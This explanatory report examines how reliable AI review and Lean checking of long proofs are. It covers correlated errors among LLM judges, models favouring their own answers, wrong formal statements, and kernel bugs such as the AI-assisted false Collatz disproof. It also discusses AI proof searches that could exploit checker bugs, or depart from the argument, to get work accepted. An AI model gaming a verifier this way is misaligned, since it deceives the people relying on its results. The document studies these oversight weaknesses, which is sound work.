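Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from more than 350 models. In one set, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a larger set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

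Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent. After this correction, more capable models still made more similar mistakes. Models judging other models' answers also favoured models similar to themselves. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate.

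Two better models can miss fewer flaws between them even if their mistakes are more similar. If two readers each miss 20% of flaws independently, both will miss the same 4%. If two better readers each miss 5%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, both will miss the same 2.6%. But because of this similarity, adding a second reader helps less as models improve.

Researchers can express this loss as an effective number of judges. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation φ, the group is worth about

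k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth only 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single judge at 71.8%, and better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an independent one.

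Human annotators scored 5.8 on the same measure of independence, but their majority opinion defined the correct answers, so some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with that majority. Whether a proof step follows is usually less a matter of opinion.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had ten models judge which of two answers was better. Their errors had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten models together gave as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Differences in model family, prompt style or training did not remove the shared errors.

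If two readers each miss a share m of the flaws, and their misses have correlation φ, both miss a given flaw with probability m² + φm(1 − m). With m = 0.1, the correlations of 0.21 and 0.39 raise the risk that a flaw in a 1,000-step proof gets past both readers from 10% to 25% and 36%, respectively. The example with 2% of flaws invisible corresponds to a correlation of 0.18, which is lower than both, so it is not especially pessimistic. But judging sentences is very different from checking proofs, and the correlations for proofs could be higher or lower.

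The poor results of these panels also depend on majority voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. It is hard to know which model to believe on a legal question, but a reader who finds a flaw in a proof can give a counterexample or name the faulty step for others to check. Proof review can therefore benefit more from a lone dissenter than most panels can, as long as somebody examines the objection.

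### Evidence from proofs

There is much less data on whether models miss the same flaws in proofs. Some of the most useful comes from Naik and colleagues, who tested GPT-OSS-120B on 140 flawed proofs with 12 different prompts. With one strict prompt, the model found the errors in 108 proofs. With the other 11, it found the errors in 29 of the 32 it had missed.

The three remaining errors are about 2% of the total. Twelve independent readings that each caught only half of the errors would have missed about one in 4,000, so they would probably have missed none of the 140. But three errors are too few to establish a miss rate that more readings would not reduce. Another AI model had identified the errors and may have been wrong about some of them. On the other hand, Naik and colleagues had tuned the prompts on these same proofs, so the readings might well miss more errors in new proofs. With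 the same prompts, Qwen3.5-35B reported an error in only 90 of the 140 proofs, and about 15% of those reports did not match the known error.

*AdvancedMathBench* compares the kinds of flawed proof that two AI verifiers accepted. Faulty reasoning or structural problems, such as incomplete arguments, accounted for 88% of one verifier's misses and 84% of the other's. This suggests a shared weakness in judging whether an argument is complete as a whole. But the percentages don't show that the verifiers missed the same proofs, and both may be high because these kinds of error are common.

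A reviewer can also share the author's blind spots. When the developers of *QED* used the same model to write proofs and, in a separate call, to check them, the checker often overlooked subtle flaws. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a grader based on OpenAI's o3 model that made significant errors on 28.9% of o3's own solutions, compared with 23.3% and 16.9% of those from two other sources. This is only weak evidence of a shared blind spot, because perhaps o3's solutions were harder to grade, and the grader could also err by being too harsh.

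Medical researchers have tested this more carefully, using questions about images. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged wrong answers without knowing which model wrote them. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors, even after allowing for how lenient it was in general and how convincing each model's errors were to others.

### Where shared misses come from

Some flaws are hard for every reviewer to find, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Walter's false claim about finite simple groups, which lasted 40 years, may be one of them. AI models also share training data, so they may all treat a false claim as established fact if it appears in several papers.

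Trust can also lead human reviewers to miss the same flaws. If five careful readers of Voevodsky's faulty paper had each had an independent 90% chance of catching the mistake, the chance of all five missing it would have been 1 in 100,000. It is much more likely that the paper's readers trusted him or that the mistake was hard to spot. Readers who accept a cited theorem without checking it will also all miss any error in it, however carefully they read the rest.

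Persuasive writing can mislead many readers at once. The o3-based grader sometimes gave high marks to solutions that merely looked complete, and it treated some fatal gaps as missing explanations. One solution gave an elaborate argument about paths but never showed that they did not cross, which the proof required. In Sun's experiment with research-level proofs, the simpler methods also made the same mistakes in trial after trial, so more trials would not have helped much.

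Finally, all reviewers usually read the same text. Any number of reviewers using the version of OpenAI's quantum games proof with the missing bar would have checked the wrong condition. If a document converter instead removes a real error, all the reviewers who read the converted text can miss it.

### Remedies that people have tested

The obvious remedy is to have one model check a proof that another wrote. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine kinds of problem, including mathematics and logic puzzles. Each model judged whether answers were correct, and the researchers calculated how much accuracy would improve if a solver kept trying until the checker accepted an answer. Checking by a model from another family helped most, and checking by the solver itself helped least. The gain shrank as solver and checker became more similar.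 Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

This result comes from short answers rather than proofs, but it supports grading proofs with a different family of models, as the *10 Problems* project does. Kohli's panel, however, came from seven families and was equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. Using a different family probably reduces shared misses but leaves the judges far from independent.

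Varying the instructions can also help, as the 12 prompts show, but it causes more false alarms. Some of the prompts that Naik and colleagues had chosen for finding errors rejected as many as 37% of sound proofs. Their final mixture of 12 readings, chosen to balance missed errors against false alarms, raised balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 percentage points. A proof needs only eight approvals to pass, so fewer sound proofs are rejected, but a flaw that only one reading catches gets through.

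A reader can also do a different task. Ospanov and colleagues had one model argue for each possible mark from 0 to 7, returning more often to marks that seemed promising or uncertain, and then judge which argument was fairest. The resulting marks agreed with human graders better than a majority vote of 16 ordinary readings by the same model. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), a model can usefully check its own work in this way because the checker can compare several attempts, concentrate on one disputed claim, look up a source or redo a calculation, and follow a human-written checklist. In a proof, recomputing an example tests a claim without relying on the author's reasoning, so persuasive writing has less influence. OSVerify also changes the task by searching for specific errors, which succeeded on the Manin constant proof.

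Switching to mechanical checking is a bigger change than switching reviewers, because a step's wording and its author's reputation don't affect whether a kernel accepts it. Even so, people used several checkers on the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In informal review, checking selected steps in Lean did little to help Wang and colleagues' model catch more flaws, and a different method helps only if it examines the parts of the proof that contain them.

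None of these tests measures the share of flaws in long proofs that every available reader would miss, and measuring it would take a large experiment. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence between programs when the required reliability is extremely high. Proof review has a less extreme version of this problem. To be 95% confident that a group of readers would miss fewer than one flaw in 1,000, researchers would need to test the group on about 3,000 known flaws, and the group would have to catch every one. Using flaws that earlier readers found would overstate the group's ability, because at least one reader has already been able to notice each of them. Planted errors avoid this bias only if they are as hard to notice as authors' accidental mistakes.

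## What can still be wrong after a machine has checked a proof

A correct kernel rejects a faulty step even if every human and AI reader would have missed it. But the theorem it accepts may not be the one people had in mind, and the kernel is itself a program, so it can have bugs. The trusted base is everything that must be right for a machine check to mean what people take it to mean. It includes the definitions behind the theorem's statement, the axioms, the kernel, the compiler that builds the kernel, and the computer that runs it. The steps of the proof are not part of the trusted base, so a longer proof doesn't automatically carry more risk.

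### Buzzard's four questions

In September 2025 an AI system called Gauss produced a long Lean proof of a strong form of the prime number theorem. *Checking large AI generated projects* (Rute, 2025) lists the usual tests for such a proof: whether Lean accepts it, whether it uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and whether a tool called lean4checker accepts it. Rute objected that these tests do not check whether the theorem is stated correctly or whether the AI exploited a bug in Lean.

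Kevin Buzzard took up the problem in November 2026, after OpenAI had released hundreds of papers with Lean code. Some people thought the code guaranteed that the papers were right, and others dismissed it because Lean had recently had a kernel bug. On his blog, Xena, he proposed four questions to ask about a Lean project, especially one that AI has written:

1. Does the formal statement match the intended theorem?
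2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Computers can compile code, compare statements and recheck proofs. Judging whether the statement is right takes somebody who understands both Lean and the subject.

### A wrong version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Buzzard gives this Lean version:

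`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

The statement is false, even though it compiles and looks right, because Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Requiring a, b and c to be positive fixes it.

Someone would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the false version without exploiting a bug. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the translator requires positive numbers but accidentally restricts n to multiples of 3. If a, b and c solved the equation for n = 3m, then aᵐ, bᵐ and cᵐ would solve it for n = 3. The restricted theorem therefore follows from the case n = 3, which mathematicians proved centuries before Wiles. The kernel would correctly accept a proof of this restricted theorem under the name `FermatsLastTheorem`.

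Wrong statements are common enough to worry about. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* describes an audit of five widely used collections of Lean problems for testing AI systems. Automated scans produced 4,833 findings, and a mechanical check confirmed 398 of them. The confirmed defects included false statements, unsound axioms, and theorems that are true only because nothing satisfies their assumptions. These are test problems, so their defect rate may not apply to a famous theorem that many people have read.

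*A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, teaches mathematicians to read Lean statements before they ask AI models to formalize their papers. *EconCSLib* (2026) describes an AI-written library for research in economics and computation that depends on the same skill, because Lean alone checks the proofs, which could run to hundreds of thousands of lines.

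### When the statement itself is long

Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated using only whole numbers and powers, but stating the classification of finite simple groups requires a definition of every group on its list, and Mathlib doesn't yet have most of the 26 exceptional ones. According to Buzzard, the file with Axiom's statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, without any proof, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

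Suppose that each line of definitions has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error that changes the theorem. A ten-line statement would then have a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and a 5,600-line statement a 43% chance. Neither figure depends on the length of the proof, which in Axiom's case is 43.1 million lines.

The actual risk for the classification is probably much lower, because many errors would have made the theorem impossible to prove. If Axiom's definition of the Monster described some other group, the real Monster would be a finite simple group missing from the list, and the formal theorem would be false. Buzzard considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

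But a successful proof cannot rule out a list that is too broad. If the definition of one family accidentally covered many unrelated simple groups, the theorem would still be true and would be easier to prove. If nine in ten errors made the theorem false and one in ten made it easier to prove, the chance that a proved 5,600-line statement was wrong would be about 5% instead of 43%. People can reduce this chance further by reading the 5,600 lines, which a few specialists could realistically do.

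### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis had a much shorter statement, but its 17 million lines came without an ordinary paper for a referee to read. The proof was released on 20 November, and a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities gave positive answers to all four of Buzzard's questions in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran the individual checks with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and published a log of them in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

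The statement was already part of Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. It takes up two lines of Lean in Sutherland's log. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, the real part of s is 1/2, unless s is 1 or has the form −2(n + 1) for some n in ℕ. Since ℕ starts at 0, the numbers of that form are −2, −4, −6 and so on, the well-understood zeros. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one there. The exception for 1 stops this artificial value from affecting the theorem.

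The definition is short only because Mathlib already defines the complex numbers and the zeta function. The statements of this theorem and four related ones that Alpöge also proved depend on 51,692 definitions and lemmas in total, compared with 1,468,418 in the whole proof. Other parts of Mathlib also use many of those definitions, so a mistake in one would probably have caused problems there.

Such a large project is hard to compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He made no claims about the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, since AI-written code could in theory delete his files. For the Riemann hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the library and got the same exported proof.

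A library could still give the familiar statement another meaning, for example by defining a different function under a lookalike name. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorem without a proof. Two separate tools, `comparator` and the comparison mode of the con-leche checker, found that the library proves exactly that statement. Sutherland also confirmed that his 8,322 Mathlib files were identical to the official ones.

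He then listed the axioms the proof uses, because an author can make code compile by assuming the desired result as an axiom. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. They state, roughly, that equivalent statements are equal, that one can choose an element from any non-empty type, and that related objects become equal when a construction groups them together.

The list of axioms also shows when a proof relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. In September Ilunga presented a short, bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that used a bug outside the kernel, in one of Lean's functions for handling text. His team had found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code. A proof that depends only on the three standard axioms does not rely on the compiler in this way.

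### Several checkers for one proof

The remaining worry was a kernel bug, so people ran several checkers. Sutherland's log had these results by the evening of 20 November:

| Checker | Who wrote it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| leanchecker | Lean's developers, using the official kernel | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | Chris Bailey | Accepted the exported proof in 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | Mario Carneiro | Accepted all 175,187 files, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on steps |
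| con-leche, newest version | Claude, under Joachim Breitner's supervision | Accepted the exported proof in just over three minutes |
| con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean 4.36.0 | As above | Gave no verdict |

The older versions of con-leche and con-ron neither accepted nor rejected the proof because they did not support one kind of type in it. The next day's joint statement lists both among the checkers that people had used successfully. The checkers ran on an exported file that contained the proof but no executable code, so malicious code in the library could not interfere with them.

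Con-leche and con-ron come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a proof of a false statement, as long as a certain version of set theory is consistent. De Moura explains that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Roughly, the model turns each Lean type into a set and each proof into a member of the set for its statement. A false statement becomes the empty set, so it can have no proof.

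This result about con-leche rules out bugs in the checker's own code and also addresses the worry that Lean's logic might be inconsistent. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner showing that a system close to Lean's can be translated into ordinary set theory with some extra axioms about very large sets. A mathematician who trusts set theory therefore needs to assume only slightly more to trust Lean's logic.

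Con-leche is written in Lean, so a bug in Lean's compiler could still affect it. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. De Moura thinks it very unlikely that the Lean and Rust compilers would have the same bug.

This checking is somewhat circular, as you would expect from DeMillo and Lipton's Regress objection. Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound, and Anthropic's models wrote both con-leche and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But other people wrote nanoda and lean4lean. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis were wrong, all of these checkers would have to have accepted it anyway, including two that have soundness proofs.

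### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Breitner built con-leche after a summer of problems with Lean's kernel. The problems centred on the famous Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly apply one rule: halve the number if it is even, and otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1. For example, starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

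On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. Lean's kernel and a copy of nanoda both accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, a contradiction. The proof had used a kernel bug and contained no information about the conjecture.

According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the bug affected certain types defined in terms of other types. The kernel replaces such a type with an auxiliary one, and it could drop some of the original's parameters in the process. It never checked the dropped parameters, so a proof could put an invalid expression in one of them. Lean's usual front end would have caught the expression, but Kumar's code sent the definition directly to the kernel. Lean's rules were sound, but the kernel had failed to apply one of them.

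Nanoda did check those parameters, but an unrelated bug in its old version made it accept an invalid expression that the kernel never examined, so Kumar's proof passed both. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the kernel bug. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

Lean's developers posted a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report. They later added further checks to the kernel and began tracking new versions of nanoda daily. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that `comparator` alone did not protect against this bug. `comparator` checks which theorem a library proves but relies on a kernel to check the proof.

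Paulson (2026) argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Lean puts too much into its kernel and that storing a complete proof for other programs to check is mostly a burden. He prefers a design that Robin Milner invented for an earlier proof assistant, in which only a small set of trusted functions can create a theorem, so there is no need to store the proof. He adds that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed. He acknowledges that bugs have turned up in Isabelle too.

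De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, contains a partial answer. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to find more bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Nobody was relying on a theorem that used those bugs, so this is weaker than the case Paulson asked for. But it shows that the two programs have different weaknesses, and Kumar's proof needed two separate bugs to get through. Stored proofs also let people check the Riemann hypothesis with several programs within a day.

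### Whether AI search makes kernel bugs more likely to matter

AI models have become good at finding these bugs. *Lean 4.32.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) reports that Patrick Hulin found one with GPT-5.6 Sol a few days before the Collatz episode. *Lean 4.34.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), from September, reports three more soundness problems that AI testing had exposed. In every case, the people who found the bugs were looking for them or published what they found, so developers could repair them.

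A system that searches for proofs could also find and exploit a bug in the checker. If a statement is false, that is the only way to get a proof of it accepted. Suppose a system tries 1,000 open problems and solves 100 with valid proofs. If it finds an exploit for 1% of the other 900, nine of its 109 accepted proofs, or 8%, will be worthless. If the problems are harder and it finds only ten valid proofs, about half of its accepted proofs will be worthless. The risk depends on how hard the problems are and how widely the system searches, not on how long the proofs are.

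As far as anyone knows, this has not yet happened in practice. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, believes that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly use Lean's weaknesses to prove something false, but he saw no sign of it. He points out that several AI results without a Lean certificate had been retracted, but none with one. This is encouraging, though people may search less hard for mistakes in a result that Lean has accepted.

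Running two checkers offers less protection against a search than against accidents. An honest mistake is very unlikely to fall where two programs both have bugs, but a search can look for such a place, as the Collatz proof shows. A checker with a soundness proof is a better defence because it has far fewer bugs to find. Breitner describes the discoveries of 2026 as a short spike, and each repair leaves fewer bugs for the next system. A proof that passes current versions of several checkers, including a verified one, is therefore probably safer than one that passed Lean's kernel alone in 2025.

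### What still grows with the length of a proof

An exploit can be very short, because once a proof has derived a contradiction, it can prove any theorem in one more line. But an exploit is easier to hide in a long library, where a single bad definition among more than a million lines would be almost impossible to find by reading. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem*, which describes a library of 1.9 million lines, rejects line-by-line reading as a realistic or even meaningful test. People have to rely on other checkers instead.

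Longer proofs are harder to recheck. The exported proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 61.6 gigabytes, and Sutherland estimates that rechecking it with `comparator` needs about 100 gigabytes of memory. De Moura mentions a project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. At the same size per line as the Riemann hypothesis export, a billion lines would fill about 3.6 terabytes. He says the current way of passing proofs to external checkers won't work for libraries that large. His team plans more compact files and checkers that re-examine only what has changed.

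If those plans fail, a very long proof may get only one check where a shorter one gets five. The kernel would be just as reliable at each step, but a bug in it would be less likely to be found.

### Papers whose code proves another theorem

A machine check can also mislead readers who assume that the code covers the paper. Buzzard found that of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, about 38, or 13%, had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4.

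OpenAI had said only that the code went with the papers, and Buzzard thinks it released some formalizations before they were finished. A reader who wants to know whether Lech's conjecture is true still has to check a long informal proof, with the usual risk of missing an error.

Mismatches also occur in systems built to translate papers faithfully. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes one that formalized 20 papers in mathematical optimization. All 20 projects compiled without gaps, but experts judged only 473 of the 494 translated items faithful to the papers. The error rate was only about 4% per item, but the papers averaged about 25 items each. If errors were independent, only about a third of the papers would have been completely faithful. Here the risk does grow with length, because every definition and theorem needs its own translation.

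### Different proofs of the same theorem

Sometimes the paper and the code have the same main theorem but prove it in different ways. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The theorem is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a faulty proof that factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while p(0) is 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to turn their argument into Lean, it used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a proof that compiled. The valid Lean proof shows that the theorem is true, but the written proof is still wrong.

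AI systems usually formalize a proof by drafting a translation in Lean and revising the code until Lean accepts it. This process doesn't reward staying close to the original argument, and if that argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues then compared the Lean code with two estimates in OpenAI's September paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The paper proves that a smooth flow can develop infinite values in finite time if a specially designed external force acts on the fluid.

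The Lean code proves a weaker version of one of the paper's estimates, a bound on the solution of an auxiliary equation. To control m derivatives of the solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the Lean version uses m + 5, so the Lean code does not establish the paper's stronger estimate. The paper's proof splits the input into waves of frequency k. Solving the equation can make each wave larger by a factor of about |k|, and the four extra derivatives make it smaller by |k|⁴, so the terms shrink like 1/|k|³, which is fast enough for their sum to be finite in two dimensions. With one more derivative, the terms in the Lean proof shrink like 1/|k|⁴. The paper's argument looks sound and is short enough to check by hand.

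The other estimate concerns the pressure near the edge of a large ball, and is a step towards showing that two solutions with the same data have the same velocity. The paper and the Lean proof reach different bounds by different arguments, and neither bound simply follows from the other. The paper cites a standard theorem about certain operators on functions. The Lean proof uses only an easier case of that theorem, but its final bound also depends on how quickly the velocity varies from place to place.

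Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, but they argue that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other. They don't claim that the paper has a flaw, and two harmless-looking differences don't show that it does.

They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. So no program can translate every text faithfully. This worst-case result has little bearing on ordinary papers, where a translator usually gets most items right, as in the *Paper2Lean* audit.

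In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) uses the comparison to argue that "Lean-verified" should not by itself count as conclusive validation. He also objects that the theorem depends on a specially designed force, which he finds far more questionable than the problem without one. No proof assistant can settle that objection, because it is about which theorem is worth proving.

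### Whether a different argument matters

According to the news report *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* (Cole, 2026), the computer scientist Martin Vechev and his colleagues at ETH Zurich found inconsistencies in work from OpenAI and Axiom and across 29 other AI-assisted proofs. In several cases, the paper and the code used different methods. The report doesn't give the share of proofs with inconsistencies or the number that affected a main theorem, so it is hard to tell how serious the problem is.

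Vechev's group built HumanLean, a system that formalizes papers in a more readable form and makes assumptions and cited results explicit. Human reviewers found no mismatches in a test on nine papers. Nine papers are too few to show that HumanLean is reliable, since a system that produced mismatches in a quarter of papers would still pass such a test about 8% of the time.

De Moura told the reporter that mistakes in stating a problem are serious. He was less concerned about differences in how a proof is argued, because Lean has still verified the theorem. He also doubted that another AI tool was the right remedy.

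He is right about the theorem. Someone who only wants to know whether a smooth flow can break down under an external force can ignore the written proof. But mathematicians also read papers to learn methods and borrow lemmas, and checking one argument with a kernel does not show that a different argument is correct.

A mathematician who cites the four-derivative estimate from OpenAI's paper relies on a few lines that no kernel has checked. The paper is more than 120 pages long and has many such lemmas, so the chance that at least one of them is wrong grows with its length, just as it would without the Lean code. Authors could avoid this by writing the paper from the formal proof instead of the other way round. Someone would still have to check the text against the code, but a mismatch would be a mistake in explaining a proof that is known to work.
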